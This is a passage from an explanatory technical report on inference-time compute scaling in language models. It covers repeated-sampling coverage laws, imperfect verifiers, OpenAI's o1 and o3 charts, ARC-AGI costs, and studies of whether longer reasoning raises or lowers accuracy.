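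The power law also can't continue indefinitely on a fixed test. In a set of 128 problems, there is a hardest one that the model can solve. Once the number of attempts is well above the inverse of that problem's success rate, the remaining failures fall exponentially. If the model has no chance on some problems, coverage levels off below 100%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats these problems as a limit of the model's capability that more sampling cannot remove. Researchers cannot easily distinguish them from very hard problems by experiment, because a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts might have a success rate of zero or of one in a million.

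Even while the law holds, failures fall slowly. *When More Sampling Hurts* points out that halving them takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, where b is the law's exponent. That factor is 6.5 for the largest Pythia model and 36 for the smallest, whose exponent is 0.194.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, reached much the same explanation independently. Levi assumed that failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, and derived

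pass@k ≈ A·(1 − c·k^(−b))

for large k, where c depends on the shape of the distribution. The factor A is the highest coverage the model can reach, so this version allows for problems beyond its reach. Fitted to Brown's mathematics and coding curves, the exponent was typically about 0.35.

Levi also tried assuming that every problem is equally hard but later attempts resemble earlier ones and so add less new information. This fitted about as well when k was large, so you can't tell from the shape of a coverage curve which mechanism produced it. For Brown's data, the spread of difficulty is the better explanation, because the team drew its attempts independently and the success rates on individual problems visibly differ.

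If the exponent depends on the model, training should be able to change it. The Pythia fits are consistent with this, since the exponent rises from 0.194 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.370 for the 12-billion-parameter model. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies how this could happen in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model learns a linear rule from examples with varying amounts of noise. Some questions are hard because the model has not yet learned the rule accurately, and some because their answers are intrinsically noisy.

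In Levi's equations, more training data raises the observed exponent, and so steepens the coverage curve, until the exponent reaches a fixed limit set by the noisiest examples. After that, training still reduces failures, but it no longer makes them fall faster with k. This implies that compute should go to training until the exponent is close to its limit, and then to more attempts.

Simulations and two small tests on real data confirmed the pattern. One test used disagreement among people labelling images, and the other used GSM8K. These settings differ greatly from a large language model. The Pythia comparison is also only suggestive, because Pythia models differ in size but not in the amount of training text.

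### Predicting coverage from fewer attempts

Making ten thousand attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict coverage from far fewer. The obvious method is to compute coverage at several values of k and fit a straight line to the points on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead count the successes on each problem, fit a distribution to the success rates, and use that distribution to calculate coverage at any k.

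In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, the distribution method had about a tenth of the other method's relative error, or equivalently needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts for the same accuracy. On Brown's data, the two methods gave similar exponents when each used every attempt. That agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't test whether the distribution method needs fewer attempts on real data.

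*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also saves attempts, by giving the model one attempt at each unsolved problem per round and dropping the problems it solves. If the original density of success rates p is a power of p near zero, the success rates of the problems left after several rounds approach a beta distribution. The rate at which the model solves those problems then gives the exponent, so pass@k doesn't have to be measured in full.

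*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines why simple forecasts fail. Coverage estimates at different values of k are not independent, because they come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. Ordinary regression assumes independent, equally noisy estimates. A power law also holds only at large k, which a small experiment may not reach.

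For example, suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term is larger at first but shrinks faster, so the second eventually dominates. Going from one attempt to ten reduces the unsolved share from 100% to 15%. If each further tenfold increase cut the share by the same factor, 0.4% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the formula gives 2.6%, about seven times as much.

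Kazdan's team also found that the earlier distribution method, which several of them had helped to develop, consistently underestimated coverage at large k because the way it sorted success rates into bins exaggerated the number of hard problems. Their replacement fits a beta distribution directly to the numbers of successes and attempts. It also directs each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because measuring an easy problem more precisely barely changes the estimate of coverage at k = 1,000. Whether its success rate is 25% or 75%, the problem will almost certainly be solved within 1,000 attempts.

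They tested the method on Brown's results for MATH and CodeContests. They predicted coverage at 10 to 1,000 attempts from an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem, then compared the predictions with values calculated from all 10,000 attempts. The new method's predictions were generally the closest. The regression did worst and sometimes predicted coverage above 100%.

Brown's formula can't predict coverage above 100%, so that last failure isn't evidence against it. The regression in the comparison, as Kazdan and colleagues write it, makes coverage itself a power of k, whereas Brown's formula makes −log(coverage) a power of k. The comparison shows that modelling the spread of difficulty works better than one common shortcut, but it doesn't show how well Brown's formula would have predicted the same values.

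The predictions were for values of k beyond the data used to make them, but the results already existed, so this was a backtest rather than a forecast. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the team couldn't measure success rates below about one in 10,000, and they note that frontier developers need predictions at values of k several orders of magnitude higher. Their method assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from earlier failures.

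Independent replication is limited too. Levi's 2024 paper, Schaeffer's, Kazdan's and part of Iyengar's reuse the attempts that Brown's team collected in 2024 from models that are now far behind the best. Their agreement is good evidence about how to analyse that dataset, but weaker evidence that new models on new problems would follow the same curve.

### Finding the correct answer

Lean's proof checker identifies any correct attempt, so higher coverage means more problems solved. For most other tasks, someone has to choose among thousands of answers without knowing which one is correct.

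Brown and colleagues tested the usual ways of choosing an answer on GSM8K and MATH: a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a combination of the two. For the smaller Llama on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting stops helping because a model's most common answer can be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. A hundred attempts will include the right answer with a probability of 99.4%, but the wrong answer will get about six times as many votes. More attempts make the vote more certain to pick the wrong answer. As attempts increase, the score of a majority vote approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most common answer,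 which can be far below coverage.

Program tests are a better verifier than voting, but they sometimes reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. Of the 122 CodeContests problems with known Python solutions, Brown's team found 35 where a supposedly correct solution failed the tests. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results when run repeatedly on the same code. Accepting a wrong program is the worse error because the search stops and the user gets a program with a bug, whereas rejecting a correct one leads to extra attempts.

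Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often that happens on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming tasks. Each has a later version with many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the larger set to check whether accepted programs were correct. They generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, using models from families including GPT, Llama and Command.

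Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, which limits how much resampling can help. Suppose that 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, while a stronger model is correct 85% of the time on its first try. The weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes, because more attempts produce more accepted programs without making them more likely to be correct. For several of the models tested, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

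Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of 0 to 8, and ignored the cost of compute. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. Extra attempts become riskier because the model solves the easy tasks early. On the harder tasks that remain, a program that passes the tests is more likely to have passed by luck.

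The result depends on the model and on the tests. For the Code Llama and Command families, the risk grew more slowly, so the best number of attempts was much higher, particularly when errors carried a small penalty. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, which suggests that better tests would raise the ceiling. The experiments covered only short programs with human-written tests, but the argument for a ceiling applies to any verifier that keeps accepting some wrong answers.

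Iyengar turns that argument into a formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A single attempt is both correct and accepted with probability tp, and accepted for any reason with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the user picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of ending up with a correct one after N attempts is

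(tp/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, tp/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The table shows the results for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones.

| Chance of success (%) after | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
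|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10%: some attempt is correct | 10 | 65 | 99.997 | 100 |
| p = 10%: the chosen answer is correct | 10 | 55 | 69 | 69 |
| p = 1%: some attempt is correct | 1 | 10 | 63 | 99.996 |
| p = 1%: the chosen answer is correct | 1 | 8 | 17 | 17 |

The same verifier is much less useful on the harder problem, because wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1 and it accepts one wrong answer in twenty. If a verifier accepts every correct answer, at least half of the answers it accepts will be correct only if the share of wrong answers it accepts is no higher than about the model's success rate. On a problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts, the verifier can accept only about one wrong answer in 10,000. The slow gains at the far end of Brown's curves come from these problems, so they are the gains that an imperfect verifier is most likely to lose.

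The verifier's errors matter less when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that, over N attempts, wrong acceptances reduce the success rate by at most N times their average rate. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, the success rate over 50 attempts falls by at most five percentage points.

Iyengar's and Stroebl's findings may seem to conflict, but they can both be true because the two papers measure different rates. Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass the tests, and presents this as a replication. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, only 2% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, against 19% of the weak model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong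 programs.

Using several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote of judges lowers the ceiling if it increases acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of correct ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

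A good verifier can still find the correct answer among the same attempts much more often than voting does. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) studied agents that search the web for facts that are hard to find but easier to check. On the BrowseComp benchmark, adding a verifier improved accuracy with less compute than running more searches and taking a majority vote. GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, reached 42% when the verifier was run several times to choose the best of eight answers. Eight attempts are too few to show where accuracy would level off.

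Iyengar proposes measuring the model and the verifier on a small set of problems with known answers, then using the formula to decide how many attempts to make, which models to use, and how much checking to do. In tests on mathematics, science questions and code, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one setting.

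The formula predicted success at much larger budgets clearly better than a fitted power law for agents fixing real software issues, and slightly better for programs with real tests. It did no better than a power law at predicting coverage alone, or at predicting success when the system submitted the answer with the highest verifier score.

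## OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts

Coverage curves are the best-studied evidence for an inference scaling law, but a chart from OpenAI did more to popularise the idea. It appeared on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the post that introduced o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A second famous chart followed in December, when o3 was tested on the ARC-AGI puzzles at two very different levels of cost.

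### What the o1 chart shows

The two panels of the o1 chart both plot the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, a 15-question contest for the best mathematics students in American high schools. The horizontal axis in the left panel is the compute used for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. In the right panel it is test-time compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. In each panel the dots lie close to a rising straight line.

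OpenAI claimed only that o1's performance "consistently improves" with more training or test-time compute, and the caption adds that it does so smoothly. The post gives no formula and doesn't explain how OpenAI varied the test-time compute. A day later, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, made a stronger claim in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which called the relationship log-linear and predicted that accuracy would rise logarithmically with compute as long as an external verifier could confirm the answer. That prediction is too general, because even with a perfect verifier the shape of the curve depends on how difficulty varies across the problems.

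In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord worked out the missing scale. The test-time axis spans almost exactly a factor of 100, which a later version of the chart with relative units confirms. Accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% over that span, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. It can't keep rising at that rate for long, since it would pass 100% with less than five times more compute.

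Ord assumes that the dots are the middle of an S-curve. An S-curve through the same two end points quadruples the odds of success with each tenfold increase in compute, and it stays within two percentage points of the straight line between them. One AIME question is worth almost seven percentage points, so it is hard to tell the two shapes apart from the chart.

OpenAI also reported o1's scores when it made many attempts at each problem. On AIME it scored 74% with one attempt, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, a majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions alone the score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with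 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000. So the gain from extra attempts varied greatly between tests, even for closely related models.

### The o3 results on ARC-AGI

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. People find the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o scored only 5%. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose, 6 and 1,024 samples per task. The results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and use a price of $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private tasks unpublished so that developers can't train on them.

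| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

On the semi-private tasks, both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample. The expensive run drew 170 times as many samples rather than reasoning for longer on each one. The chart therefore shows the effect of parallel compute, although many readers took it as evidence about longer reasoning.

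The extra attempts raised o3's score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 30 on the o1 chart. Part of the gap arises because an S-curve flattens near the top. But o3's odds of success also rose less, by a factor of 1.4 per tenfold increase, compared with four for o1 on AIME.

Two points can't determine the shape of a curve either. Another 170-fold increase in compute would cost about $780,000 per task. At that budget, a straight line through the two semi-private scores would reach 99%, a power law or an S-curve would reach about 94%, and a curve with a ceiling could stay near 88%.

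The costs are also less reliable than they look, because they depend on which price is applied to the same number of tokens. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original price of the cheaper public run as $6,677, or $17 per task. ARC Prize later applied the much higher price of another model, o1-pro, which raised the figure to $167 per task. ARC Prize's table still lists that figure, although the $80 token price it now uses for the other rows gives $22.

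Outsiders could not add points to the chart, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% on the benchmark at its low setting and 53% at medium.

### Ord's criticism

A month after the o3 results, Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that people were misreading both charts. A straight line on them means exponentially rising cost, because the logarithmic scale is on the horizontal axis. It would mean exponential progress if the scale were on the vertical axis, as on most logarithmic charts.

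Ord wrote that this exponential growth in compute is the usual mark of brute force. The repeated-sampling curves in *Large Language Monkeys* also look straight between about 20% and 80%, so the o1 chart doesn't show whether o1 did better than repeated sampling. Ord guessed that it did, but saw little evidence in the published data. ARC Prize had already noticed that o1's curve resembled Ryan Greenblatt's results on ARC. Greenblatt had used GPT-4o to write 2,048 programs for each task and checked them against the examples. This method reached 43%, and its accuracy also rose in a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

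Ord's last objection was to the comparison between o1 and o3. The best o1 score on ARC Prize's chart was 32%, and o3 reached 88%. But o3's low-compute setting used more than ten times as much compute as the lowest o1 setting, and its high-compute setting used more than a thousand times as much. Because no one had tested both models with the same amount of compute, readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much came from more compute.

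The point about the axis is correct arithmetic, but the comparison with brute force is weaker. With repeated sampling, accuracy rises slowly only when it is averaged over problems of very different difficulty. A straight line on the o1 chart may therefore reflect the mix of questions on AIME as much as the way o1 reasons.

Training compute also gives poor returns. By Kaplan's formula, halving the loss takes about a million times more training compute. Ord acknowledges in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that all kinds of compute scaling are quite inefficient on most standard metrics.

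How disappointing a curve looks also depends on how much each extra point matters. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) points out that five extra points of reliability can matter far more at the top of the scale, where they remove the last failures, than in the middle. In such cases, it suggests plotting the negative logarithm of the failure rate, so that each tenfold cut in failures raises the curve by the same amount.

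### What better scaling would look like

Ord treats a steeper curve and a higher plateau as signs of real progress. A curve that only shifts to the left reduces the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, which Ord considers a lesser achievement when compute requirements rise exponentially. Ord's example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip lines of play that can't affect its choice of move. Pruning halves the exponent in the compute required, which doubles the slope on such a chart. Ord also cites a chart of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts' scores rise more steeply with time than any model's.

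The plateau is a good criterion for comparing systems. If an old system levels off at 40% and a new one at 80%, no amount of inference compute will make the old one match the new one. However, applying this criterion requires paying for runs long enough to show both curves flattening.

Comparing models by the slope of their curves can be misleading. A model that goes from 20% to 60% has a steeper curve than one that goes from 40% to 60% over the same budgets, but it never scores higher than the other model. Slope in percentage points also changes along an S-curve. If each tenfold increase in compute quadruples the odds of a correct answer, a score of 33% rises by 33 points, but a score of 80% rises by only 14. To compare slopes fairly, researchers need the same problems and a similar range of scores.

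OpenAI later published charts with overlapping budgets, comparing o1 with o3 in April 2025 and o3 with GPT-5 that August. Ord measured the gaps and found that each new model needed about a third as many tokens as its predecessor to reach the same score. This shifts the curve to the left, which is the lesser kind of progress by Ord's criteria. But on a curve as steep as o1's, a threefold reduction in tokens adds about 14 points at a fixed budget. OpenAI made two such reductions within a year, and constant-factor improvements like these matter a great deal if developers can keep finding them.

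METR sees some reason to believe that newer models gain the most at high spending levels, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly reach at any price. That would also count as progress by Ord's stricter criteria.

### Falling prices and Ord's forecast

Exponential growth in cost is much less of a problem if prices fall exponentially. Suppose a score rises by 30 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the price of useful computation falls by a factor of four each year. A user with a fixed budget then gains about 18 points a year until the curve flattens.

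In an interview summarised by TubeGraph, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that a ChatGPT query costs about a penny, while people would pay millions of dollars for solutions to critical problems. That leaves room for spending to grow by eight orders of magnitude, but it doesn't show that performance would keep improving over that range. AIME couldn't test this, because o1's trend line would reach the maximum score within the first order of magnitude.

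The fourfold rate comes from Ord, who multiplied Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms by a 1.4-fold yearly fall in hardware prices. At January 2025 prices, the more expensive o3 setting cost about $3,000 per task, compared with Ord's figure of $3 for a human. At a fourfold improvement each year, closing that thousandfold gap takes five years. Ord's best guess was that AI systems would beat o3's 88% at human-level cost in less than six years, and he described the o3 results as a glimpse of what the same money would buy in 2030.

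On 1 June 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.67 per task at its low effort setting, and 91.5% for $0.91 at medium. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. Ord's estimate of "less than six years" was literally right, but the drop in cost took less than a year and a half, so the rate behind the estimate was far too slow.

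The fall from $4,560 to $0.67, a factor of almost 7,000, exaggerates how much faster prices fell than Ord's rate implied, because the more expensive o3 run cost 170 times as much as the cheaper one for 12 extra percentage points. The cheaper run is a fairer starting point. It scored 75.7% for $26, and according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% for $0.49. The price therefore fell 53-fold in eleven months, while Ord's rate implied a fall of less than fourfold. Developers also had time to prepare for this kind of puzzle, so prices for other tasks may have fallen more slowly.

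The forecast misjudged how quickly new models would shift the curve. Ord had warned about this weakness, saying that past gains in training efficiency might be a poor guide to future gains at inference. Even a perfectly accurate scaling law for o3 would not have prevented the error.

### Newer curves

ARC Prize now publishes scores at several effort settings for many models, so outsiders can see parts of the models' curves. For Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-1, going from medium to maximum effort multiplied the cost by 2.6 and added one point to the score. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, going from low to medium effort raised the cost by 42% and the score from 62.2% to 71.7%, and going from medium to high raised the cost by 15% and the score by 0.4 points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this pattern as typical, with curves levelling off as reasoning time grows.

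ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on it in June 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the following scores and total costs for GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

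| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard scaffold, maximum effort gave the best score at the lowest cost, probably because a model that plans each move better needs fewer moves. The scores from these runs would rise when plotted against effort but mostly fall when plotted against dollars. Changing the scaffold mattered more than any change of effort.

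OpenAI has also plotted how often its models solve a single research problem with different amounts of test-time compute. The problem is Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. One of OpenAI's models disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Because the curve covers only one problem, it can't be produced by differences in difficulty between problems. But OpenAI chose the problem after a model had already solved it, so the curve is little evidence about open problems in general.

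In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposed making plots of performance against compute the normal way to report results. He also proposed revising companies' preparedness frameworks, their rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to allow for realistic use with large budgets. ARC Prize had reached a similar view of benchmarks in 2024, when it wrote that a system whose compute can vary has no single objective score.

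An experimenter can make such a chart in more than one way. METR distinguishes between scoring one long run at successive moments and making separate runs with different budgets. The two methods agree only if the agent behaves the same whatever budget it expects, and a sensible agent would plan differently for a week of work than for a day. METR also notes that giving every task the same budget produces a different curve from keeping the same average budget and letting the system use more on harder tasks.

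### The six tests

The o1 and o3 charts fall well short of the standard set by training scaling laws. The o1 panel covers a hundredfold range of compute and the o3 results cover a 170-fold range, but the test requires at least a thousandfold. OpenAI didn't publish an equation or a forecast for larger amounts of compute with either chart, so nobody could compare its curve with alternatives or show that its forecast was wrong.

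The charts only partly meet the requirement that the measured quantities be well defined. Accuracy on a fixed exam is comparable across compute budgets, but OpenAI didn't define the compute on the o1 chart, and the dollar cost of o3's runs changed tenfold depending on which price ARC Prize used.

The charts' best result is that their slope has been replicated. Ord found about the same slope, with scores rising from 20% to 80% for a hundredfold increase in inference compute, in Epoch AI's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and in ARC Prize's data for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. He also reports that some combinations of model, method and benchmark have a different slope, often a worse one, or level off below 80%. The o3 preview's slope was much flatter, at 5 points per tenfold increase.

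Any accuracy curve must flatten before 100%, and ARC Prize's curves often flatten earlier. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published a way to predict where a particular model's curve will flatten.

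## Longer reasoning in a single attempt

The o1 chart and the o3 results do not establish whether one model gets steadily better as it reasons for longer within a single attempt. Researchers have since tested this on many models, and the results vary with the task, the model, and how the experimenters changed the length of the reasoning.

### How experimenters change the length

The most direct method is to control when the model stops reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *s1* with a technique they called budget forcing. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on only 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. The trained model writes a special marker when it moves from reasoning to its final answer. The researchers inserted this marker early to cut the reasoning short and make the model give its best answer so far. They blocked the marker and added the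 word "Wait" when they wanted longer reasoning, to prompt the model to recheck what it had written.

Forcing the model to continue when it tried to stop raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two of the 30 problems. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same experiments, shows results for blocking two, four and six attempts to stop and says only that the trend "extrapolates to some extent".

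*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses budget forcing in two ways. In the first, the experimenters add "Wait" a set number of times. In the second, they keep adding it until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens, so the horizontal axis measures reasoning length directly, in tokens. Both methods test the effect of the interruption as well as the effect of length, because the model has to continue from a point where it would have stopped.

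Most developers now offer an effort setting instead, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways they produce it. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort words in its instructions. Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 in training for exceeding a token budget on each problem, and Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a numerical effort value and a penalty per token. "High" therefore means something different for each model. These methods mostly reward particular lengths, so training doesn't guarantee that a higher setting will do at least as well on every problem.

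The third method compares a model's long answers with its short ones, without intervening on the model. It requires the fewest resources, and its results are the easiest to misread.

### Why natural variation misleads

A hypothetical model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and it does better on both kinds when it reasons for longer. Hard questions take more work, so it writes long answers to 90 of them but to only 10 of the easy ones.

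| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 answers, 90% correct | 10 answers, 100% correct |
| Hard questions | 10 answers, 20% correct | 90 answers, 40% correct |
| All questions | 100 answers, 83% correct | 100 answers, 46% correct |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that long reasoning nearly halves accuracy.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) tested five reasoning models and four conventional models on eight benchmarks, usually with five runs per question. On the benchmarks with graded difficulty, the reasoning models used more tokens on the harder problems and got fewer of them right.

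In calendar planning, token use kept rising with difficulty and accuracy held up fairly well. On the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, token use stopped growing at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels while accuracy kept dropping. We can't tell from either result what would have happened if the same model had reasoned for longer on the same problem.

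Differences in token counts between models also don't reliably predict differences in accuracy. DeepSeek's R1 scored 56.0% on the 2025 AIME and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58.7%, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. The advantage of reasoning models also depended on the task. On a set of logic problems, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96% and the conventional GPT-4o 13%. On questions about the positions of objects on a map, o3-mini scored 80% and GPT-4o 66%, and the conventional Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat R1.

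In one experiment, Balachandran and colleagues deliberately varied the compute by calling GPT-4o up to 256 times in parallel, or up to 32 times in sequence with feedback after each wrong answer. The extra calls raised its accuracy on easy travelling-salesman problems from 42% to 95%, but made little difference on hard ones. For o1, the sequence with feedback worked better than parallel attempts. However, the feedback came from a critic that knew the right answer, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get.

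Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of difficulty more precisely. They tested five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made by training smaller networks on R1's output. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The researchers varied the size of each task from 2 to 500 items, with 100 examples of each size.

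The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the number of items n:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)·e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate for a problem of size zero, and p∞ is the success rate that remains for very large problems, for example from guessing. The decay scale ν measures how large a problem the model can handle. In the addition task, it rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. If p₀ is close to 1 and p∞ close to 0, the smallest model correctly adds 100 numbers about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%. The decay scale grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69, so doubling a model's size multiplied it by 1.61.

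We would expect an exponential if a model had a small, constant chance of a slip at each number. A decay scale of 26 corresponds to a chance of about 4% per number, and a scale of 364 to about 0.3%. Laber and colleagues did not establish that this is the cause, and they suggest other limits, such as a model's ability to write longer reasoning than its training data contained.

The length of correct answers grew as a power of problem size. In the list-position task, doubling the list made correct answers 43% to 48% longer. Larger problems led to both longer answers and lower accuracy, so a chart that pooled all the sizes would show long answers failing more often even if the extra tokens did no harm. The researchers never varied the reasoning length on a fixed problem, so their exponential describes difficulty rather than returns to compute.

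The opposite mistake is to infer that extra reasoning helped when it didn't. An agent might spend $1 on a task that takes a person an hour and $10 on one that takes ten hours, and succeed at both. A chart of task length against cost would rise steeply, even if spending another $9 on the shorter task would have achieved nothing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* predicts that a model's costs will at first rise in proportion to task length, as a person's pay does, and that each further gain will then require increasing amounts of extra compute. Only results from that later stage can show whether more reasoning helps with work the model could not otherwise do.

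### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. In their controlled design, they requested a reasoning budget, from none up to 16,384 tokens in some tests, or used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. In their natural design, they gave no budget, drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Every rank includes one answer to each question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't distort the result.

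Even with ranking, one answer may be longer than another because the model made an early mistake and then wrote thousands of tokens about the resulting contradiction. In that case the mistake caused the extra length, and cutting the reasoning short would not have prevented the failure. The controlled design provides better evidence of causation, although the requested budget only loosely determined how much the models wrote.

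The simplest task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, so the answer was always two, but the prompt also contained irrelevant probabilities or computer code. With irrelevant mathematics in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. This happened in both designs. R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural design, so this is weaker evidence that longer reasoning caused the drop.

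Other tasks gave other patterns:

- With irrelevant code in the prompt, Opus 4 fell to about 80% in the controlled design, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.
- When the task was to predict students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led several models to put less weight on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the models 8 or 16 worked examples largely cured this.
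- On logic-grid puzzles, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again as its budget grew. In the natural design, its longer answers were consistently worse.

The same model gave two different curves on the same puzzles, depending on the experimental design. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthink when they set their own length. But in the longest answers they found repeated second-guessing and attempts to resolve contradictions, which would also appear if a hard or botched attempt simply took longer.

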